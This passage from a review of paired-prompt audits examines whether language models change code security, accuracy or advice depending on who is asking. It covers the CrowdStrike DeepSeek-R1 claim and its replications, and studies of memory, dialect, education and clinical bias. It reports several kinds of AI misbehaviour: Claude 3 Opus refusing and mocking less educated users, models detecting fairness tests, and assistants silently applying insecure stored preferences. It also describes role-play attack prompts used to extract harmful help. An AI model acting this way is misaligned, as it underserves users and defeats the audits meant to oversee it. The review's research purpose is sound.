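Another AI model scored the code in each output from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike employee scored 85 outputs by the same rules. Measured against the employee's scores, the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable programs that are flagged. Random grading errors would make a real gap look smaller. It would be worse if the judge graded more harshly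 when the code mentioned Tibet, and the human check is too small to rule this out, since 85 outputs is less than one per setting.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have led it to associate certain names with negative traits, a form of emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike has not tested this explanation.

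### How strong the evidence is

CrowdStrike published no margins of error, so the ones below are a separate calculation from its counts. Each setting has $50\times5=250$ outputs. If the baseline also has 250 and all outputs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19\times0.81}{250}+\frac{0.272\times0.728}{250}}\approx0.038.$$

The rise of 8.2 points is then about 2.2 standard errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 16 points. Taken alone, it would just pass the usual 5% threshold for significance (p = 0.03).

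The comparison is doubtful because the Tibet prompt added both a place and an industrial control system. An earlier account of CrowdStrike's research, Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, gives a rate of 22.8% for a control system with no place or group named. If both accounts describe the same tests, nearly half of the rise came with the control system, and naming Tibet added only 4.4 points.

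| Comparison | Vulnerable code | Difference (points) | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Control system in Tibet against nothing added | 27.2% and 19% | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Control system in Tibet against control system alone | 27.2% and 22.8% | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Control system for Islamic State against control system alone | 42.1% and 22.8% | 19.3 | 3.4 |

The Islamic State result is much stronger. The calculation assumes about 97 outputs, because R1 refused 61% of those requests. But the identity of a terrorist group is relevant to whether a model should help, so a difference there isn't obviously a defect the way worse code for Tibet would be. The refusals also complicate the comparison, because the requests R1 accepted may not be typical of all 250.

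The five runs of each task aren't independent either. In a paired design, the standard error should be based on how much the difference varies across the 50 tasks, but CrowdStrike didn't publish results by task. The uncertainty could be smaller than the figure above if the context had a similar effect on every task, or much larger if the effect came from a few tasks. In the extreme case where all five runs of a task always agree, 8.2 points amounts to about four of the 50 tasks changing from safe to unsafe. If four tasks changed by chance, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight.

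CrowdStrike compared 120 settings with the baseline, so even if context made no difference, about two of them would still show a rise as large as Tibet's. With a Bonferroni correction, a rise would have to be about 14 points to be significant. That is probably too strict, since CrowdStrike expected politically sensitive names to matter and wasn't searching 120 equally likely candidates. Rises across several sensitive names would also be better evidence than a rise for any one of them, but outsiders can't easily judge this without the other settings' results. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gives a figure for one very specific Tibetan scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general.

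CrowdStrike probably has the data to settle this. Its list contains 13 named organisations, 11 general descriptions such as "for a healthcare provider", and eight political or geographical phrases. Testing every combination would take 225 settings. Using the named organisations alone and combining everything else would take exactly 121, the published total. If that was the design, each political or geographical phrase, such as "based in Tibet", appeared in 12 settings and 3,000 outputs. Comparing each set of 3,000 with the matching 3,000 that name no place or group could detect a difference of about three points, if the outputs were independent.

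Even a firm result for Tibet wouldn't prove that politics was the cause. Tom's Hardware, drawing on a Washington Post report, lists other explanations, including that the training data contains far more material for programmers in the US than in Tibet. A control phrase such as "a company in Bhutan" could help separate these explanations, because code for that company should also be worse if thin data were the cause. CrowdStrike's list has no politically neutral place as rarely mentioned as Tibet.

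### A failed replication and a test across industries

Soon afterwards, Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh tried to reproduce the result so they could study its cause. Their *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes four approaches.

In the test closest to the original, Kroiz and Singh used two of CrowdStrike's political phrases and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each and an AI judge scoring from 1 to 5. They saw no noticeable difference, either in these scores or when the judge answered a yes-or-no question about one particular flaw per task. They also tested general programming ability, which held up. R1 began refusing only when the prompt described a company working to promote Falun Gong and added that it was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". Finally, they ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark, and used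 static analysis, which checks code against rules without running it. They again saw no noticeable difference.

The first approach provides little evidence for or against an effect of the size CrowdStrike reported. With 100 outputs per setting, it had only about a 28% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%. Its actual baseline was much higher, since a commenter found that the judge had rated 85% of the code vulnerable with no political phrase in the prompt. If the phrases raised the *odds* of vulnerable code as much as in CrowdStrike's test, the rate would rise only to 90%, and a test this small would detect that about one time in five.

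The 85% also suggests that the two teams measured different things. CrowdStrike didn't publish its tasks or its instructions to the judge, so Kroiz and Singh had to write their own. They say they have no security background. They counted any score of 3 or more as vulnerable. The commenter first suspected false alarms, then read some of the code and agreed that it was insecure.

The static-analysis test is the best evidence against CrowdStrike's claim. With 282 outputs per setting and a baseline near 19%, it would detect a rise of eight percentage points about two times in three. Together, the four attempts make a very large effect of those two phrases less likely, but they can't rule out the effect CrowdStrike reported.

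The closest later test, *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), varied the industry instead of the politics. It asked seven models to write code for nine tasks, each designed around a different kind of flaw. The 5,355 prompts were either neutral or set in one of eight sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure, such as energy and nuclear power.

Two analysis programs flagged 14.0% of the code from neutral prompts and 11.4% from the industry prompts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). None of the eight sectors differed significantly from the baseline, even before correction for multiple comparisons. After correction, the test could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more, so the lack of significance doesn't by itself exclude an effect as large as CrowdStrike's. The estimates are more informative, because every sector's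 rate was lower than the baseline. For nuclear power, the sector with the highest rate, a simple 95% interval runs from about seven points below the baseline to six above.

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran included two controls that CrowdStrike lacked. The first changed only the vocabulary, for instance replacing "database" with "patient database", and gave a rate of 13.2%. This control mattered because their full industry prompts had accidentally left out a worked example that the neutral prompts contained and, in three of the nine tasks, specified a different operation. The second control used two ordinary industries, online shopping and online education. Its rate of 10.5% was close to the critical sectors' 11.4%, so the small drop was not specific to critical infrastructure.

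*SecDrift* provides almost no evidence about DeepSeek-R1. The model returned code for only 43% of the prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B returned none. Both are reasoning models, and the test capped replies at 2,048 tokens, so they may have reached that limit before writing any code. The analysers flagged just 1.8% of the code that R1 did write. R1 has therefore scored 19%, 85% and 1.8% without any political context, depending on the tasks and the grader. Static analysis also misses many vulnerabilities. When the researchers read 90 programs from the six tasks in which the tools had flagged nothing, they found 24 vulnerable, including 14 of 15 that let an attacker insert a script into a web page.

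Details about the developer seem to matter little as well. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, de Souza and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026) gave 18 descriptions of users, varying in nationality, gender and experience, to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. In more than 35,000 programs, they found no systematic pattern in security flaws and only negligible differences in style and ease of maintenance. These null results don't contradict CrowdStrike because they come from other models and contexts, but they make it less likely that just any added detail is enough to disturb a model's code.

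### Separating language from political setting

CrowdStrike's prompts described customers in Tibet or Taiwan but were written in English. Real requests may differ in both setting and language, and testing only one can't show their combined effect. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varies the two separately, using English and Korean prompts set in the US and South Korea. The US data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute built the test, which measures how much a model helps with dangerous requests, such as those about weapons, terrorism or fraud.

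Of its 1,235 tasks, 670 mention particular places or institutions. Each of these has four versions, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (American or Korean). For the Korean setting, translators replaced each American detail with a local equivalent and kept the harmful aim. For example, Groom Lake, a US military site, became the Anheung Test Site. The other 565 tasks have no such details, so they have only an English and a Korean version.

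Three AI judges answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it explains how to obtain a restricted material. The answers, weighted by severity, give a risk score $S$ from 0 to 100. With four versions, Lee and colleagues can check whether the effect of language depends on the setting:

$$\left(S_{\text{English, US}}-S_{\text{Korean, US}}\right)-\left(S_{\text{English, Korea}}-S_{\text{Korean, Korea}}\right).$$

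A result of zero means the two effects add together, so a tester could measure them separately. A positive result means switching to Korean lowers the risk score more in the American setting than in the Korean one.

Across 14 models, Korean wording lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. After correction for multiple comparisons, the combined effect differed reliably from the sum of the two only in two Korean models, K-EXAONE (7.7 points) and Kanana 2 (7.0).

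Refusals of harmless requests also rose in Korean, up to roughly double in some cases, so the lower scores don't show that Korean speakers get a safer product. The language effect also depended on how the requests were written. The main prompts used tricks such as role play, which experts had refined against mostly American models and which may work less well in translation. When Lee and colleagues removed the tricks and asked directly, the average effect of language shrank from 10 points to 0.9. That average combines opposite effects, since the closed models from US companies still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, while the five international open models complied more often, by 6.0 points. An audit that used only one style of request would have reached the wrong conclusion for one of these groups.

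Lee and colleagues also checked whether their judges were equally accurate in every version, which CrowdStrike did not do. The panel that agreed best with human graders on the original English prompts had an F1 score of 0.88 on those prompts but only 0.75 on the fully Korean versions, so they chose a different panel, whose scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.86. Its accuracy still varied between versions, but human grades on a subset of 97 tasks showed an effect in the same direction for all five models checked, and the effect was significant for two. The results cover one pair of languages and countries. In CAGE, another Korean benchmark, adapting prompts to Korea made attacks more successful.

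### Stored preferences that change later code

Several assistants keep a long-term memory of what users tell them, so two people who type the same request can get different code. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an assistant stores an insecure shortcut that a developer mentioned while debugging.

The researchers used 100 Python tasks and 94 tasks in C, C++, Go and JavaScript. For each task, they found the pattern that would make the code insecure and told the assistant to remember it as a preference, such as "Please remember that I prefer using hashlib.sha1() for ease of debugging." (SHA-1 is an outdated way of fingerprinting data.) In a new session, they gave the assistant the task without mentioning the preference, and ran it three times. They compared the results with runs with memory switched off.

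On Python tasks, the vulnerability rate rose by 13.8 percentage points for ChatGPT, 11.3 for Gemini, 4.7 for Grok and 2.7 for Qwen. Across all five programming languages, the increases ranged from 2.7 to 50.3 points. The rate averages the chances of getting at least one vulnerable program in one, two and three attempts, so it is higher than the single-attempt rate. Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash in the summer of 2025, so those figures describe old models.

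The stored preference was itself insecure, so it was relevant to the task, unlike "based in Tibet", and an assistant that followed it was partly doing what the user asked. But the developer had wanted the shortcut for debugging, and the assistant applied it to later work, usually without mentioning it. ChatGPT referred to the stored preference in 2.3% of its outputs and Gemini in 10.3%.

Warnings increased too little to offset the added risk. With the memory in place, ChatGPT included warnings with 27.6% of its vulnerable programs, up from 22.0%, and Gemini with 15.2%, up from 13.9%. Chen and colleagues subtract these increases from the increases in vulnerable code and report a "risk-warning gap" of 5.4 and 14.0 points. The subtraction mixes a share of all programs with a share of the vulnerable ones. A clearer measure, calculated from the same figures, is the share of all programs that were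 vulnerable and came with no warning. It rose from about 41% to 46% for ChatGPT and from 47% to 60% for Gemini.

How often the models gave warnings depended heavily on how the preference reached them. When the researchers put the same words in the user's prompt, ChatGPT gave warnings for 67.4% of its vulnerable programs and Gemini for 57.5% of its own. A tester who pastes a user's history into the prompt may therefore see far more warnings than the user would.

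The preferences also tended to persist. Storing a different insecure preference never replaced the old one. An explicit contradiction replaced it in ChatGPT. Gemini kept both entries but then wrote code about as safe as it did with no memory. Adding as many as 14 harmless preferences, such as a naming style for variables, didn't weaken the effect in ChatGPT.

These results are close to a worst case, because the researchers matched each stored preference to the task that followed. A real developer's single bad preference would affect only the tasks where it applies, and the study doesn't measure how many developers have one. It also has no condition with only harmless preferences stored, so it can't separate the effect of the insecure content from the effect of having memory on.

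Asking for secure code reduced the vulnerability rate by 19.7 to 33.6 percentage points on tasks where the memory had caused the flaw, but in ChatGPT it also reduced the share of working programs by up to 15.9 percentage points. Screening preferences before storing them did better. An AI filter caught all 57 insecure entries that Chen and colleagues gave it, but they didn't test it on harmless ones, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

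## Audits that change the user: education, language, dialect and identity

An assistant's memory can also hold facts about the user, such as where they grew up or when they left school. Those facts shouldn't change the answer to a science question, and a paired-prompt audit can test whether they do. Researchers have run many audits that vary the user, or a patient or job applicant the model has to assess. Some found large gaps between groups and others found none.

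### Biographies in front of exam questions

The biography audit mentioned earlier, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026), varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The researchers put a short first-person biography before each of 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. A control condition had no biography. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B.

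All three models were less accurate on TruthfulQA when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native speaker. On SciQ, the drop was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama and not significant for GPT-4. Accuracy fell furthest for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. To isolate the effect of education, Poole-Dayan and colleagues then wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and nearly the same wording. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

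| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
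| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |

Only Claude fits the expected pattern of lower scores for less educated users. Less education lowered its SciQ score by 2.4 points for an American and by 25.5 points for an Iranian, so an audit that varied education only among Americans would have missed most of the harm. GPT-4 showed no significant difference. Llama did worse on SciQ with every biography, but its score was lower for the more educated American than for the less educated one, so low education can't explain its lower scores.

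The refusals also came mainly from Claude. Averaged over all the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% in the control, 3.77% for more educated foreigners and 3.01% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 and Llama refused less educated foreign users no more often than the control. Refusals count as incorrect answers, so they account for part of Claude's drop in accuracy, and Claude often answered the same questions correctly for other users. It told one user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village." The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for more educated users. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it also avoided some topics, including nuclear power, reproductive anatomy and the 9/11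 attacks.

The biographies are the main weakness of this experiment. GPT-4 wrote most of them when asked for someone "very uneducated" who, in the non-native version, also "speaks poor English." In a 2024 version of the paper, the team acknowledges that such biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the results. As a check, the team adapted real biographies of PhD students from university websites, and it reports no systematic difference between real and generated ones. But Llama scored 67.4% on SciQ with the generated biography of an educated American and about 90% with the real ones. Claude scored 69.3% with the biography of one less educated Iranian and about 80% with those of two others. With so few biographies for each kind of user, some of the measured effect is due to the particular text used.

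All three models date from early 2024, although MIT News still called them state-of-the-art in February 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models.

### Newer models, other languages and non-native English

The closest follow-up changes the language of the questions instead of describing the user. *KatotohananQA* (2025) is a Filipino version of TruthfulQA. The models tested averaged 94.72% in English and 83.87% in Filipino, but GPT-5 had no gap.

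A model that closes the gap between groups of users on one task can still show a gap on another. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 88.6% of news questions for the US and Canada and 75.4% in Hindi, the worst category for every chatbot. Language and region changed together in that test, so thinner news coverage may explain part of the 13-point difference.

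Errors in the test can also create a gap between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) rechecked a multilingual benchmark on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.6% in English and 82.4% in French. After the researchers corrected the test data and the rule for extracting the model's answer, the scores were 99.6% and 98.8%, reducing the gap from 15.2 points to 0.8.

Many people write to a model in imperfect English instead of their own language. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) built 190,911 variants of real requests for writing help, at different levels of fluency, and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The least fluent requests got substantially worse responses than the most fluent ones. The responses mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests, though not their misspellings. This is better evidence about current users than the biographies are, because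 it starts from real requests instead of invented life stories.

### Stating an identity and sounding like it

Few users state their race or schooling, but many reveal something about themselves in how they write. Sociolinguists study how people react to dialect with the *matched guise* method, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They gave a model a tweet in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Standard American English and asked it to describe the kind of person who would say it.

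The models associated the AAVE tweets with more negative traits, such as "lazy". But when a prompt mentioned race explicitly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans in positive terms, according to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics*. The dialect effect persisted in larger models and after training on human feedback. These models would have passed an audit that used only explicit labels.

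*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to comparisons, which are closer to how an employer might use a model to rank candidates. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B rated 2,019 pairs of tweets, each pair expressing the same intent in the two dialects, from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated the AAVE tweets lower on intelligence, politeness and articulation and higher on aggression, and the gap grew when the two tweets appeared side by side. Naming the dialect widened the gap further, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues had found for race labels.

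The pairs are flawed as a controlled comparison because real users wrote the AAVE tweets and paid annotators wrote the standard versions, so dialect isn't the only difference between them. The gap also wasn't consistently larger in side-by-side ratings for other versions of Llama. Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias by training Llama 3.1 8B to give both tweets in a pair the score it had given the standard one. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement often didn't carry over to side-by-side ratings.

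*Dialect vs Demographics* tested the help users receive, which may be good even from a model that rates their tweets as unsophisticated. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B completed 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same sentence with "White" or "Singaporean" in place of "Black". In others, the instruction was in AAVE or Singlish, the English of Singapore. Across six versions of each prompt, the two models produced 26,628 responses.

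On the two models tested, stating a Black identity raised refusals and made the completions less similar to the Wikipedia text. Using dialect cut refusals to almost zero and made the completions slightly more similar to that text than a plain request in standard English did. The dialect responses were also more negative in tone, especially about politics and religion. But the dialect results come from only one instruction per dialect. The AAVE instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", while the control version didn't ask for help at all, and the text to complete was always in standard English. A chatty request for help in any dialect might have reduced refusals too.

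#### Different cues for the same group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of cue to a user's demographic group: a first name, AAVE, an earlier conversation by a real user from the group, and a stored note such as "User is a Black male". They used 14.8 million prompts to ask GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B for advice about symptoms, salaries and legal rights.

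For each prompt, the researchers measured how much adding an identity cue changed the answer. The change depended more on the kind of cue than on the group it signalled. With the same kind of cue, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98. For the same group, the shifts from different kinds of cue correlated at only 0.66.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. However, because a cue could be tested with up to a million prompts, even trivial gaps can count as a reversal. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports a similar result for age in one of its datasets. The difference between users aged 35 to 54 and older users changed sign depending on whether the user stated their age or an earlier conversation implied it, but both differences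 were tiny.

Models also recognize a user's group more reliably from some cues than from others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of Black users from an explicit note, 8.6% to 35.6% from names (depending on the list of names), 9.7% from dialect and under 2% from an earlier conversation. If a model treats people differently only when it recognizes their group, and it recognizes the group in a share $s$ of prompts, a true gap of $d$ shrinks to $s\,d$ in the audit. The number of prompts needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so the audit needs about $1/s^2$ times as many. For GPT-5.2, an audit that uses names would need between 8 and 135 times as many prompts as one that uses an explicit label.

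This calculation may be too pessimistic, because a model can decline to guess a race that it could have guessed. A model may also not need to recognize a user's race for its answers to differ by dialect. OLMo 2 never classed an AAVE user as Black, but its answers showed the largest dialect gaps of the three models, presumably because it was responding to the wording itself.

### Clinical audits with large differences

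Medical audits usually vary the patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes one of the largest, published by Omar and colleagues in 2025. They wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, changing the patient's social and demographic details, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs from nine models. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for others, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the differences are too large to be a by-product of the number of outputs.

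In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues changed patients' gender and the way their messages were written, then compared models with clinicians on the same altered cases. They report that both kinds of change affected the models' treatment advice more than the clinicians'. The comparison is useful because rewriting a message can hide or play down a symptom, which should change clinicians' answers too.

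*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) makes a similar comparison between changes of gender and changes of tone. Changing a patient's gender lowered Llama's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average. With changes of tone, accuracy was 13.7 points lower for GPT-4o and 16.6 points lower for Qwen. When the patient used colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether a visit was necessary was 73.6%, against 95.3% at baseline. However, only two of the sets of cases had tone versions, while the baseline pooled more sets, so some of the drop may come from harder cases. Clinicians' accuracy barely changed with gender but changed more with tone, which also suggests that the rewrites or the mix of cases affected the results.

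Education seems to have weaker effects in health care. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found biases linked to patients' sex, ethnicity, income and insurance more often than to their education.

### A pain audit that found no gap

US doctors give less pain treatment to patients from racial and ethnic minorities than to White patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether language models do the same. The model read a case, rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment. Versions of a case differed only in the patient's identity, which was one of eight combinations of race and sex, either stated or suggested by a name. Young and Matthews compared the results for each identity with those for a White man with the same case.

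An audit can easily miss bias when its cases give the model the answer. In an early pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 60% to 100% of responses. Young and Matthews therefore replaced the rating with descriptions of behaviour such as pacing and grimacing.

#### Paired seeds and the noise floor

To limit the effect of randomness, Young and Matthews ran the model on both patients in a pair with the same *sampling seed*, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while it writes. They also measured the *noise floor*, the share of answers that change when only the seed changes.

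With the patient's identity stated outright, Gemma 3 12B's decision about strong opioids differed 17.9% of the time between two runs of the same prompt with different seeds. It differed 19.3% of the time when both the identity and the seed changed, and 5.7% of the time when only the identity changed. An auditor who hadn't measured the variation between seeds might have reported that race or sex affected nearly one decision in five. Fixing the seed made no clear difference, however, for about half of the configurations that accepted a seed, including every one with reasoning switched on.

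#### Several names per group

The first study's name condition used two names for each group. Gemma rated pain slightly higher for each of the seven other identities than for White men. With one name per group, that would have looked like a small bias in favour of the other groups.

The two White men's names gave different results. The other patients' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Gemma had rated pain lower for Greg Baker than for any of the 15 other names, so the apparent group effect came mostly from one name. Young and Matthews didn't formally test the difference between names and treat this explanation as a hypothesis. The same problem could affect the audit of biographies, which often used a single text to represent a whole kind of user.

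#### The case as the unit of analysis

The first study ran six cases with five seeds each, giving 30 pairs for each stated identity. But repeated runs of one case aren't independent, so it is safer to average the differences within each case and then compare the cases.

Their test calculates how often differences this large would arise if each case's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Six cases allow $2^6=64$ patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/64=0.031$. That is too large to remain significant after correction for comparisons across seven identities, so six cases could not have produced a significant result, whatever the models' answers were. The second study added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician.

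#### The minimum detectable effect

For paired differences with standard deviation $s$ across $n$ independent units, the minimum detectable effect is

$$2.80\times\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.960 and 0.842, the two $z$ values from the earlier formula for comparing groups. When Young and Matthews treated each pair in the first study as the unit, the smallest detectable difference in strong-opioid recommendations was between 4 and 14 percentage points. When they treated each case as the unit, the uncertainty was too wide to rule out differences of about 20 points.

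They also ran *equivalence tests*, which check whether a difference is reliably smaller than a chosen margin. Passing such a test is evidence that a gap is small, whereas merely failing to find a significant difference is not.

#### What it found

The second study covered 17 models in 24 configurations and produced 58,080 responses. Of 1,386 comparisons between identities, 25 had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone could produce up to about 69 on average. None of the 25 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point.

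Six differences remained significant after a weaker correction within a single configuration, and all favoured Black patients whose race was stated. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about ten percentage points more often than to White men. The choice of model mattered far more. The share of responses recommending the high dose for a White man ranged from 6% for Gemma 3 12B to 93% for Llama 3.2 3B.

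The result for pain ratings is strong, but the one for opioids is weaker. On Q-Pain, 68 of 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid could still be larger than five percentage points. Nine of the 17 configurations offered one to at least 95% of the White men, so they could not have offered one much more often to any other group. The answers were short and in a fixed format, and the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were small, older ones, so the results don't show how a leading model would write a long treatment plan. Neither study was preregistered.

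### Hiring, lending and a test with planted gaps

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, chose their main test before collecting data. They gave job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Only the names differed, with five names for each combination of race and sex. The models rated each case, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

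To check that the method could find a gap, the researchers added artificial ones to the triage rankings. The method estimated a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 places as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller gap included zero, so the method could miss a real gap of that size. In hiring, the researchers could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest one in an earlier study of charitable aid, but they couldn't do so in lending or triage. In the hiring ratings, Black applicants had a small advantage, about half the size reported in that study.

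Being first on the list was worth 0.11 places, as much as any demographic effect in the rankings. The models also identified obvious tests. When four applications differed only in the names, the models always ranked them equal, and when asked the purpose of the request, they answered 89% of the time that it was a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore mixed names with applications of different quality and balanced the combinations across many lists. The models then gave that answer only 2% of the time.

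Finding no difference on average doesn't rule out differences in particular uses of a model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested each résumé with 80 Indian names and found no overall difference in scores, but it found possible differences for some pairs of model and job.

### Equal access and unequal tone

Models can answer everyone and still address people differently. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice using 30 prompts, varying whether the user was younger or older, male or female, and born in the US or an immigrant. Neither model refused. GPT-4 hedged significantly more when the user was a younger man, and Llama's emotional tone varied more widely across groups.

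The study measured hedging by counting words such as "might" and "could" per 100 words. The answers were about 135 words long, so one extra "might" raises the rate by roughly 0.7. The study ran each prompt only once per identity and model, without a noise floor, and an automatic word count doesn't show whether the advice was worse. The study is a good reason to measure more than refusals, but weak evidence that GPT-4 serves young men badly.

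Newer models also adjust to who is asking. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities through the coding tool Claude Code. They used 70 ordinary Americans to measure how much results normally vary from one person to another. Well-known AI researchers and executives got slightly harsher grades than these users and slightly lower confidence estimates (by 1.4 percentage points when Claude predicted its own behaviour). For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the drop in confidence was 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. In a comparison of 24 models, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users. These shifts are mostly small and not obviously harmful, but an audit that used invented names would have missed them.

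### Why the results disagree

Newer models probably do have smaller gaps on some tasks. The best evidence comes from the Q-Pain cases. The original Q-Pain study found significant differences in treatment by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, while Young and Matthews, using the same cases with more recent models, found none that remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction, and all six favoured Black patients. The prompts and statistics also changed between the two studies, so the results can't be attributed to newer models alone. Model age also can't explain everything, because Omar and colleagues found large differences in 2025 in models about as old as some of those Young and Matthews tested.

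Audit results also depend on which labels are tested and which decision is measured. Omar and colleagues included homelessness, income and sexual orientation and looked at referrals and imaging, while the pain audit varied only race and sex and looked at pain treatment. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use changed priorities harmfully but race, language and insurance did not. Finding no effect of race on one task is therefore weak evidence that homelessness will have no effect on another.

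Statistical power explains some of the remaining conflict. Omar and colleagues had 20 times as many cases as Q-Pain, which would make the margin of error about 4.5 times smaller if the cases varied equally. Names are also weaker cues than labels, so a study that uses names needs a larger sample for a null result to be equally informative. But low power can't explain the null result for pain ratings, where the equivalence tests limit any gap to a fraction of a point. For pain ratings in short answers, the evidence favours little or no racial gap in the models tested. No null result of similar quality exists for less educated users or non-native speakers of English. The large effects in Claude 3 Opus are out of date, but the 2026 evidence on fluency still points to worse service for less fluent users.

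### Adaptation or defect

A good assistant should sometimes answer two people differently. It can explain a science question in simpler words to someone who left school early, but the correct option stays the same, so Claude's lower accuracy and its refusals were defects. An immigrant asking for career advice may need to hear about work visas, but loses useful information if the answer leaves out the better-paid jobs that a US-born user hears about.

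Tonneau and colleagues chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender. Their salary prompts, for instance, stated the job, location, education and experience. For other questions, an auditor has to decide which facts, options and warnings every user should get, and let vocabulary and examples vary. In medicine, some identity details are evidence. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black Americans, so Young and Matthews repeated their first analysis without the sickle cell case, and the conclusions didn't change.

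The mirroring that Zhou and colleagues found is harder to classify. Plain vocabulary may suit someone who is still learning English and wants to understand the answer. The same person asking for help with a job application probably wants better English than they can write themselves, so a model that matches their level has failed them. A researcher would have to ask them which they wanted.

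## Studies in hospitals and with recruited users

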